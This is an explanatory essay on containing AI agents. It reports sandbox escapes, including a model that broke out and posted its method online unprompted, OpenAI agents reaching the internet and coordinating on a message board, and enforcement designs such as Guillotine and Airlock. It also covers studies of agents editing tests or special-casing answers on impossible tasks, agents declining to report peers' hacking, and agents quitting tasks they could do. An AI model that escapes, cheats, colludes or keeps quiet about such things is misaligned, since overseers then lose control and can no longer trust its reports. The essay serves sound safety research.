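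Testers sometimes ask a model to break out of a sandbox to find out whether the sandbox would hold against it. Anthropic reports such a test in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. A simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge.

The model succeeded, gaining broad internet access from a computer that was meant to reach only a few chosen services. The researcher learned of this from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several hard-to-find but technically public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success.

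The model escaped through an opening that the designers didn't know about, but so far as the test showed, the opening led only to the internet. The computer it controlled was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic says the model didn't show that it could reach its own weights or any of the company's internal systems.

The model could complete the test only by getting a message to someone outside, so some outside contact was likely. The request gave it a reason to send the email but not to publish the method, which could have helped other people or AIs repeat the escape. A tester can avoid some of this risk by letting the model prove its success without messaging anyone outside.

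*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests that works this way, called SandboxEscapeBench. Each test puts the model in a container inside a virtual machine. The container has a deliberate weakness, which the model must use to get out and read a file of secret text stored elsewhere in the virtual machine. The virtual machine has no known vulnerabilities, so a model that succeeds is still confined. The file lies between the inner and outer sandboxes, as Conitzer's off switch does.

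The secret text also makes scoring simple, because a model shouldn't be able to supply it without leaving the container. Some models often wrongly claimed success, and they got no credit for those claims. The 18 tests cover settings that give a container too much power, faults in container software and flaws in the kernel. Models often escaped through common configuration errors, and Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded at least once on every test.

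Even these designers left openings they didn't know about. During development, models reached the secret text in four unintended ways, two of which used default login details that were still active in the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues found these openings by reading the transcripts of successful runs, then closed them. Without that check, they would have credited the models with exploiting the intended weaknesses, so an unknown opening can make a test's result wrong even when it causes no harm.

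In longer runs, models also sometimes crashed the container or the whole virtual machine while trying to exploit a flaw. These attacks stayed contained but could disable the outer sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure by the model, reasoning that in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent from acting.

The benchmark also protects the host much more than it protects the network. The models had an internet connection but no search tools, so an agent could contact an outside computer without escaping from the virtual machine. In the terms of the Inspect guidelines, two layers of host isolation do not replace network isolation. The British hacking exercise a few months later showed what a capable model might do with such a connection.

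### When the alarm works and the stop fails

On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the internet during a task that involved searching for information. OpenAI had meant the model's requests to go to a stored copy of the web, but the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes much of OpenAI's report on the incident.

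The problem was an incomplete filter on a more basic background service, not the stored web pages. The sandbox had this service and may have needed it.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic mechanism that should then have ended the run failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

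Detection was far faster than in July, when it took OpenAI more than eleven days. In July, OpenAI also took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the activity, and that delay had shrunk much less. If the September alert was of the highest severity, the run continued for about two hours longer than OpenAI's new 30-minute rule allowed.

An alarm and a stop must both work to end a run, whereas two walls contain a system if either one holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each part works 90 per cent of the time and that failures are independent. At least one of the two walls then holds 99 per cent of the time, but the alarm and stop end the run only 81 per cent of the time. A better alarm can't raise that figure above 90 per cent unless the stop improves too. People can step in when a stop fails, as they eventually did at OpenAI, but they may react more slowly if they expect the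 run to stop automatically. Developers can test a stop by triggering it on purpose in a harmless run.

OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training run was safe enough to carry out, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, which was false. It also assumed that "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded", which may have been false too. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a later review found other attempts that the monitors had not flagged, but the article is AI-written and confuses two earlier incidents, so this detail needs better support. Neither assumption was about ending a run once the monitors had found a problem.

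The known harm was small compared with July's. But *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the research firm Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent might also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this. Kahn concludes that the security improvements OpenAI announced in August were insufficient. This is clearly right about the network controls, but the speed of the alert suggests that the monitoring work had some effect.

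OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run further attacks of its own on the system. It also decided to start a new training run, with changes meant to make the model behave better, rather than resume training the model that had escaped. This was more cautious than its restart on 7 July. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), OpenAI resumed training its advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the escape.

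## Placing enforcement outside the AI's machine

The network filter that failed at OpenAI in September had a gap, but even a filter without gaps can fail if it runs on the same machine as the agent. An agent that takes control of the machine's kernel can change the list of allowed sites, stop the program that checks the list and rewrite the log. Red Hat's inner sandbox had this weakness.

Capable agents can take over such machines. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester at the security company Trail of Bits, who concluded from the successes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent skilled at hacking. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's strongest models also escaped from hardened virtual machines when it had them attack its rebuilt training environment.

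Two research designs therefore assume that the AI may take control of its own machine, and enforce the rules from somewhere it can't reach. NVIDIA (2026) argues for the same separation by comparing agents with web pages. It says the web became safe because browsers stopped trusting the code in pages, not because web developers promised to behave well.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a new kind of hypervisor for AI models powerful enough to threaten humanity. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. An ordinary hypervisor takes turns on the same processor cores as the programs it confines. It leaves traces in shared parts of the chip, such as the caches that hold recently used data, and a confined program can use those traces to learn about the hypervisor.

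Guillotine would give the AI and the hypervisor separate cores. The AI's cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores could pause the AI's cores, read and change their memory, run them one instruction at a time or cut their power. They could also prevent the AI from adding new machine code to its own program, in case it tries to improve itself. Under that restriction, a coding agent could not compile a program and run it on the AI's cores, so it would have to send the program to another computer.

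The AI could reach other devices only through openings that Mickens and colleagues call ports. To look something up in a database, it would write a request in memory it shares with the hypervisor, then signal a hypervisor core. The hypervisor would check the request and, if it seemed reasonable, query the database itself and write the answer to the same memory. The AI would need a port even to reach the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a large model's computing. This might slow the model considerably, but the paper gives no estimate and says only that Guillotine would make a model more expensive to run.

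At the normal setting, the AI could, under this supervision, receive any input and send any output through its ports, with outputs going to networks, storage or industrial machinery. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute that Mickens directs, describes Guillotine as "air-gapped", but that is true only at the stricter settings, which cut the AI's connections.

A separate misbehaviour detector would decide when to move to a stricter setting. Mickens and colleagues leave the detector's design open. It might scan the AI's inputs and outputs, or examine the calculations inside the model. Guillotine would supply the detector with evidence and carry out its decisions, so a dangerous request that the detector missed would get through.

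There are five stricter settings. The first restricts some of the AI's inputs and outputs or logs more of them. The second closes every port but leaves the AI's cores running so that people can examine it. The third turns everything off and disconnects the cables. The last two are modeled on physical fail-safes in nuclear plants and aviation. One damages the cables so that somebody has to replace them, and the other destroys the equipment by means such as fire or flooding.

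Seven human administrators could also change the setting. Any three could tighten it, but loosening it would take five. An AI would therefore have to win over five of them to loosen its restrictions or to prevent the others from tightening them, because if it had only four, the remaining three could still tighten them. An AI that wanted to shut down, like Conitzer's, would have to persuade only three.

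In Guillotine, the administrators' console and the hypervisor would exchange regular signals, and the system would go offline if either stopped receiving them. The system would therefore stop even if a shutdown command could not get through, but a false alarm would also interrupt harmless work.

A Guillotine hypervisor would refuse connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, to keep contained AIs from improving one another. This wouldn't stop AIs from cooperating through a shared server, as agents did at OpenAI in July.

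Guillotine is a proposal that would need new processors, and the paper reports no prototype or measurements. Some of its parts have precedents, such as small hypervisors that researchers have mathematically proved free of several kinds of error. Mickens and colleagues also want laws that require dangerous models to run on such systems, with inspections of the buildings and reduced liability for companies that comply. Without such laws, a developer could avoid the expense by using ordinary computers. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, describes Guillotine's basic idea as giving AI safety policies the technical enforcement that many lack.

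### Airlock's two virtual machines

Airlock, a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, needs less new hardware than Guillotine, and its developers have built a working prototype. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) published the design in November, citing the escapes at OpenAI as a reason. It confines the computer on which an agent runs its tools, whereas Guillotine would confine the one that runs the AI model. With Airlock, the model can run elsewhere.

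Airlock runs two confidential virtual machines on the same computer. The processor prevents the host's operating system from reading or changing the memory of either one. The agent and its tools run in one machine, and the software that enforces the rules runs in the other, called the Airlock machine.

If the enforcing software ran on the host, an agent that escaped from its virtual machine could attack it. If the software ran in the agent's virtual machine, the agent could attack it without escaping. When the agent and the software run in separate confidential virtual machines, an agent that controls both its own virtual machine and the host still can't directly read or alter the software.

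Before the agent starts, the user gives the Airlock machine lists of the sites the agent may contact and the files it may read or change, along with any credentials it needs. The processor's firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, then reserves memory that only the two virtual machines can use. It also removes any memory that the agent's virtual machine shares with the host.

The agent's virtual machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. It has one virtual device for network traffic and another for files, and both lead to the Airlock machine. Neither the agent nor the host can change these connections while the system is running.

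### One upload and one refusal

Suppose the agent has fixed the double-charging bug in the online shop, and the code-hosting site is on the user's list. The agent tries to open a connection to upload its work. A small program beside the agent intercepts the attempt and passes it through the shared memory to a supervisor in the Airlock machine. The supervisor, which comes from NVIDIA's OpenShell, checks the destination and the type of web request against the user's rules.

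If Airlock's log is on, the Airlock machine records the new connection and waits for a receipt from a ledger on another computer. It then opens the connection through its own network card. The supervisor also acts as a credential proxy, replacing the agent's fake access key with the real one. The site receives the fix, and the supervisor passes the site's reply back to the agent.

Suppose instructions planted in a web page lead the agent to try to send the shop's customer records to an attacker's server. The agent has already taken over the kernel of its virtual machine, so it can disable the program that intercepts its connections and forge any request. But its only route to the network still leads to the supervisor, which treats every request as untrusted. The attacker's server isn't on the list of allowed servers, so the supervisor doesn't open a connection.

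The agent can't steal the real access key, and Abdollahi and colleagues intend this protection to hold even if the agent reaches the network without going through the Airlock machine. A badly designed website could still reveal a key by repeating it in a reply.

The Airlock machine handles file requests similarly, checking each one against the user's rules and recording whether it allowed or refused the request. These checks apply to every program in the agent's virtual machine, including any that the agent has taken over.

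Some agents in the earlier incidents disabled monitoring or tampered with records, a problem the log also addresses. Airlock copies its records to a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. If an agent later took over the Airlock machine, it could destroy only records from the last few seconds that had not yet reached the service. It could not hide an earlier encrypted web connection, because each one opens only after the service confirms that it has the record. The log lists where connections went but not everything the agent sent over them, so investigators might know that the agent had uploaded something without knowing what.

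### What Airlock costs

No commercial processor with the required Arm security features was available when Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock, so they used a small development board, the Radxa Rock 5B+, and software that imitated the missing features. They call the results a best-effort approximation. Both Airlock and the ordinary set-up had a total of three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory.

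They summarise the cost as a loss of less than 15 per cent in file performance and in the delay for small messages, and a drop in network bandwidth of half or more. The detailed results vary more than this suggests:

| Operation | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Most file operations | At most 14% overhead |
| Small writes that must reach the disk at once | 35% lower throughput; 2.5 times the delay |
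| Exchange of 64-byte messages | 12% less delay |
| Exchange of 256-kilobyte messages | 118% more delay |
| Bulk data between the agent and the supervisor | 51–70% lower throughput |

The loss of bandwidth would usually matter little. Even at its slowest, the link between the two virtual machines carried 4.1 gigabits a second, while the board's network card can carry only 2.5, so the card would probably be the tighter limit on a large download.

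Abdollahi and colleagues also gave an agent 12 tasks, such as searching the web and processing images, and ran each six times with and without Airlock. The agent used a model on OpenAI's servers. Tasks took an average of 85.7 seconds without Airlock and 91.4 seconds with it, an increase of 7 per cent. The log added another 4 per cent, mostly because each new encrypted web connection waited about a quarter of a second for its receipt.

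Waiting for the model took up more than 70 per cent of the time, which hid much of the slowdown. The part of each task that ran on the board took a third longer. An agent that spends hours building and testing software would therefore be slowed by more than these averages. The averages are also imprecise, because an agent doesn't take the same steps in every run. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4 per cent sooner with Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to need fewer steps. The researchers did not check whether the agent completed the tasks correctly.

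For most users, keeping the rules out of the agent's reach would be well worth these delays. The need for suitable hardware is a bigger obstacle. NVIDIA's Sentry software instead runs the checks on a separate chip. According to NVIDIA (2026), this chip controls the agent's only path to its model, so it can cut off that access without relying on the host. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving Airlock's checks to a similar chip in future.

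### Flaws in the enforcer

The argument that Airlock is secure rests on its design and assumes that the processor, its firmware and the Airlock machine all work correctly. The performance tests don't show that it would withstand a determined agent. The Airlock machine runs a full Linux kernel, the same version as the agent's virtual machine. By default, the Airlock machine's kernel directly handles network data from the agent, which makes transfers faster but exposes a complex program to whatever the agent sends.

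A kernel flaw that lets an agent take over its own virtual machine would not automatically work against the Airlock machine, because the agent can't run programs there. It would need a flaw it could reach through the network device or the file device. If it found one, it could disable the rules and use the real credentials, although the older log entries would survive. Mickens and colleagues want Guillotine's hypervisor to be simple enough for engineers to prove it correct. Airlock is not that simple, because it is designed to use existing software.

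The two virtual machines also share a chip, so an agent working with a compromised host could signal to it by varying the load on the processor, much like Lampson's service. Airlock closes some of these covert channels but doesn't guarantee to close them all. Guillotine would share less hardware because it uses separate cores and memory. Airlock's guarantees also exclude physical attacks and denial of service, such as a host that refuses to run the agent.

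### The choice of what to permit

Airlock's guarantees also don't cover what an agent does with a remote service it is allowed to use, or whether the agent's output is correct. If the agent's bug fix contains a security hole, the Airlock machine will still deliver it to the code-hosting site. The shop may then install the faulty code on its own computers, which Airlock does not control.

CoSAI, a coalition that publishes guidance on AI security, describes an agent for a gym whose limits covered which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A protected enforcer could apply a narrower rule, but somebody would first have to recognise that the agent needed one and work out how to check it.

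The July escape at OpenAI shows why this choice matters. Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the package server was the agents' only permitted way onto the network. If OpenAI had used Airlock and put that server on the list, the Airlock machine would have forwarded any request of a permitted type, including one that exploited a flaw in the server. So Airlock probably would not have prevented the escape, but its separate log for each sandbox could have made it easier to tell which agent had done what.

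Agents could also have continued to leave each other messages on the server. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that email, Slack or shared documents could carry harmful instructions between personal agents in the same way. Airlock can block these services completely, but an agent that answers its user's email must be able to read and send it.

Airlock would help more against an opening that a developer doesn't know about, such as the internet connection in Irregular's tests. An agent in Airlock can reach only the sites on its list, and testers can check the configuration before they rely on it. But developers can also allow too much access on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute chose to give its agents open internet access, and Airlock would have allowed that too.

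Engineers at Microsoft reached a similar view while building an agent that helps run cloud services. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, explains that human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials made it more autonomous but less safe. The team moved control out of the model and into the system around it, reasoning that "if the environment permits it, the agent will eventually do it". This is a good argument for both an enforcer that the agent can't alter and a short allowlist, since the enforcer will permit everything on the list.

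A short list will also block some requests the agent needs for legitimate work. If the shop's tests require a package from an unlisted site, the supervisor refuses the connection. The user can add the site, but Airlock itself adds no way for the agent to request an exception or report that it can't finish the task without the site.

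## Letting an agent stop or report a broken task

When a sandbox blocks something a task requires, the agent may have no legitimate way to finish. It can repeat what has already failed, make up a result or look for a gap in the boundary. Designers can offer a better option by letting the agent end the task and tell someone why. This gives the agent no extra access, unlike a granted request to act outside the sandbox. The sandbox can let through as little as one agreed word, which is enough to report that a task is broken.

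An agent needs a reason to stop or report a broken task. Developers commonly train agents by rewarding them for completed tasks. If stopping earns no more reward than failing, an agent does best to keep trying as long as it has any chance of a reward, even if that chance depends on breaking a rule.

Developers can't easily avoid the problem by setting only tasks that have a solution. OpenAI says that unstable systems and small configuration errors in very large training runs make it hard to ensure that a model can solve every problem in the intended way. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site inside the test environment and make it show a particular update time, but the site had no control for setting the time. The agent found that its browser had far more power over the machine than it needed, used that power to take control of it, and changed the time.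 It received a reward for doing so.

### The unsolved tasks at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 rarely gave up on their tasks. OpenAI found in its records of ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If OpenAI counted each discussed task once, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

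Agents were also more likely to join the board when they used more reasoning effort. OpenAI had given some of them far larger budgets than its public products allow, to measure the most they could do.

An agent that had given up on the intended solution started the main message board. According to METR, it had concluded that the flaw named in its instructions could not reveal the secret text it had to find, and then posted a message asking other agents for ideas. One agent that later joined the attack reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

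All this makes it plausible that hopeless tasks drove the agents towards the boundary. An agent could end its run by submitting an answer, but it had no way to end the run without failing. OpenAI didn't run a comparison group that had an acceptable way to stop, so the evidence doesn't show how much difference one would have made.

Time could also explain the link with reasoning effort. An agent that solves its task stops working, while one that is stuck has many more hours to come across a message board, as does one with a larger budget. The link could reflect this opportunity as much as any growing willingness to break rules.

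An unsolved task may also be difficult rather than impossible. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be attacked through the intended flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that went unsolved. Perhaps the estimate is too high, or perhaps models got some answers without using the intended flaw, since OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer. Many of the July agents already had a correct answer and kept going because they thought the scorer would reject it. An agent that is still trying to pass may not use an option meant for impossible tasks.

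METR's investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to other agents' hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, and none of these alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." None of the agents searched for a way to report, so designers probably can't rely on an agent to find a reporting route that its instructions don't mention.

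Separating these explanations requires keeping the task the same and changing the agent's circumstances. *The Troy Moment* (2026) does this by giving agents an impossible task and varying the threat of punishment, claims of authority, the wording of the instructions, the actions available and what the agents learn about other agents' behaviour.

### Flagging an impossible coding task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a simpler experiment that tested the option to stop or report a broken task. The researchers took problems from two standard coding benchmarks and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions asked for a program that recognises prime numbers, a test might require it to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions when the two conflicted, so a model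 could pass only by cheating. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote programs that gave a special answer whenever they recognised the faulty test.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time, and its o3 model 49 per cent, when given realistic repair jobs in large software projects with tests that contradicted one another. The prompt told them to stop and explain the problem if they found a flawed test, but the software running the experiment didn't let them stop. It returned each failed submission for another attempt, up to ten in all.

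Zhong and colleagues then gave the models a phrase to submit if they found an error in the task. Submitting it requested human help and ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9 per cent and o3's to 12 per cent. The effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time, was much smaller.

Giving GPT-5 a working exit reduced its cheating on these tasks far more than instructing it to stop. Changing from a looser prompt to the strict one had lowered its cheating rate only from 66 to 54 per cent, although a similar change on simpler problems had lowered it from 92 to 1 per cent. The smaller number of chances to cheat when a model leaves early can explain little of the improvement, because allowing repeated attempts raised the average cheating rate across all the models only from 33 to 38 per cent.

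Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests from the models. Cheating fell almost to zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable problems. Models given the option to stop or report a broken task could still use the tests, and the researchers describe the loss of performance on solvable problems as "relatively small".

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Gomez with eight models. Without any safeguard, the agents cheated in 23.6 per cent of runs. A structured way to report problems lowered the rate to 15.0 per cent, slightly better than the 16.9 per cent with a simple instruction not to cheat. A written policy against cheating lowered it to 9.7 per cent. With both the policy and the reporting route, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and no agent that reported a problem also cheated.

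When Gomez's agents reported a defect, they described it correctly 99.4 per cent of the time. Such reports would be very useful to whoever repairs the task. The figure doesn't measure how many defects the agents missed, or noticed but didn't report.

Letting an agent stop or report a broken task can do little to prevent cheating on a task that works. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks that could be done honestly but also offered a shortcut to a high score. The agents took improper shortcuts in 57.1 per cent of runs, often after recognising that the result was invalid. A prompt about validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

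### Permission to quit

Sometimes an agent should stop even though it could finish. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 144 scenarios where a language model simulated tools such as a bank account, a smart lock or a medical records system. The user meant no harm but left out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, but the agent can't be sure whom it would be letting in.

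Each model worked under three prompts. One offered no way to quit. Another told the agent it could quit at any time. The most detailed one required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A separate model scored each run for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 3.

Simply telling agents that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, though GPT-5 quit in less than 1 per cent of the scenarios. Telling agents when they must quit raised the average by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that the option to quit doesn't overcome on its own.

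The small average loss hides large differences between models. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 points of helpfulness on average, while the six open-weight models, most of which rarely quit, gained about 0.04. These are some of the results with the most detailed prompt, compared with no option to quit:

| Model | Scenarios in which it quit | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
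| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned nearly three-quarters of its tasks and remained almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest this is because agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is likely in scenarios built to make mistakes easy, where Claude's helpfulness started at only about 1 out of 3. Even in these scenarios, GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its helpfulness. The explanation would be less true of ordinary office work, where most requests are safe to carry out. An agent that had to quit whenever it couldn't rule out a bad consequence might refuse to send an email.

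### An exit that is too easy

If an agent can report broken tasks, the share of its reports that are false alarms depends on how many tasks are really broken. As an invented example, suppose an agent reports 90 per cent of broken tasks but also wrongly reports 5 per cent of sound ones. If 22 per cent of its tasks are broken, about one report in six is a false alarm. If only 1 per cent are broken, about five reports in six are false alarms. Someone has to examine these reports, and people who keep finding nothing wrong may stop reading them. Babcock and colleagues had the same worry about tripwires.

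If agents quit whenever success looked unlikely, a test of ability could also make a dangerous model look safe. A stronger model or a longer attempt may solve some of the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks. Testers therefore have a good reason to want persistence, even though it helped cause the July incident.

Training has to make stopping worthwhile on a broken task without making it worthwhile on a hard one. Suppose that completing a task earns a reward of 1, correctly reporting a broken task earns *r*, and a false report earns nothing. Write *b* for the agent's estimate of the probability that the task is broken, *h* for its chance of completing the task honestly, and *c* for its chance of getting the full reward by cheating. If it simply chooses the option with the highest expected reward, it will report the task when

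*r* × *b* > the larger of *h* and *c*.

If *r* = 0.5, an agent that is 95 per cent sure its task is broken expects 0.475 from a report, so it stops unless it thinks cheating has a better chance than that. On a hard task that it thinks is probably sound, with *b* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.2, a report is worth only 0.05, so it keeps working. It would abandon that task too if developers rewarded every stop with 0.5. If they gave no reward for stopping, it would never stop while it had any hope of a reward from continuing. Real models don't calculate this precisely, but the inequality shows why an exit works better when cheating is also unlikely to succeed. Gomez's results roughly fit this, since the reporting route worked best alongside a policy against cheating.

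After the July incident, OpenAI said that an agent given a corrupted, broken or impossible task should ask for clarification or stop safely. In training, it is more widely using graders that score how a model did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary.

The word "correctly" matters because without it the model could earn a reward by giving up on every task. But the grader must then know which tasks are broken. Developers know this if they break tasks on purpose, as Zhong and colleagues did. They can't always know it for tasks like the 198, which may be impossible or just too hard for current models. A model that has practised only on planted contradictions might also miss a task broken in a less obvious way.

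Later results on whether models stay within bounds are encouraging. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, while Astra did so in none.

This result is weaker evidence about safe stopping. A model could reach 0 per cent by reporting the task, by giving up without saying so, or by trying harmless things until its budget ran out. Only a report lets people know that the task needs repair. OpenAI also changed both the early training data and the grading for Astra, so the improvement can't be credited solely to rewards for stopping. According to the model's system card, a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

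### How this differs from an off switch

A model that flags a broken coding task gives up a reward it had little chance of earning honestly, but it still has the goal of doing the work. Conitzer's off switch requires much more. The AI has to prefer shutdown to working, and to press the switch as soon as it can, even halfway through a task it could finish.

The flag and Conitzer's switch are also meant for nearly opposite situations. An agent needs the flag when it can't do its task, whereas the switch is for an AI that has become able to leave its inner sandbox. Many of the July agents were in both situations, because they couldn't solve their tasks but could get out. Designers could offer both mechanisms. A flag might have removed the agents' reason to try to get out, and a switch outside the inner sandbox could have stopped those that tried anyway, but only if they had wanted to press it.

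The scenarios with simulated tools come closer to Conitzer's case, since models abandoned tasks they were able to carry out. But a prompt had told them to, and ending one simulated task is a much smaller step than shutting down for good. METR also describes some of the July agents risking or ending their own runs to gather information that might help other agents cheat. Models evidently don't always protect their own runs, although these agents had a purpose no developer would want.

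These experiments support Conitzer's choice to give the AI an explicit goal of using the switch as well as access to it, because GPT-5 almost never quit when the prompt only mentioned that it could. The experiments give less support to the assumption that a capable AI will always press the switch immediately. A fall in cheating from 54 to 9 per cent would be a great improvement in a coding product, but the informal theorem doesn't allow for a 9 per cent failure rate.

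It is also unclear whether models will become more willing to leave as they improve. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on impossible tasks. This is worrying for a design that relies on its exit most when the AI is most capable. But the newer Claude models in their experiment cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Astra stayed within bounds where GPT-5.6 Sol often did not, so better training could reverse the trend.
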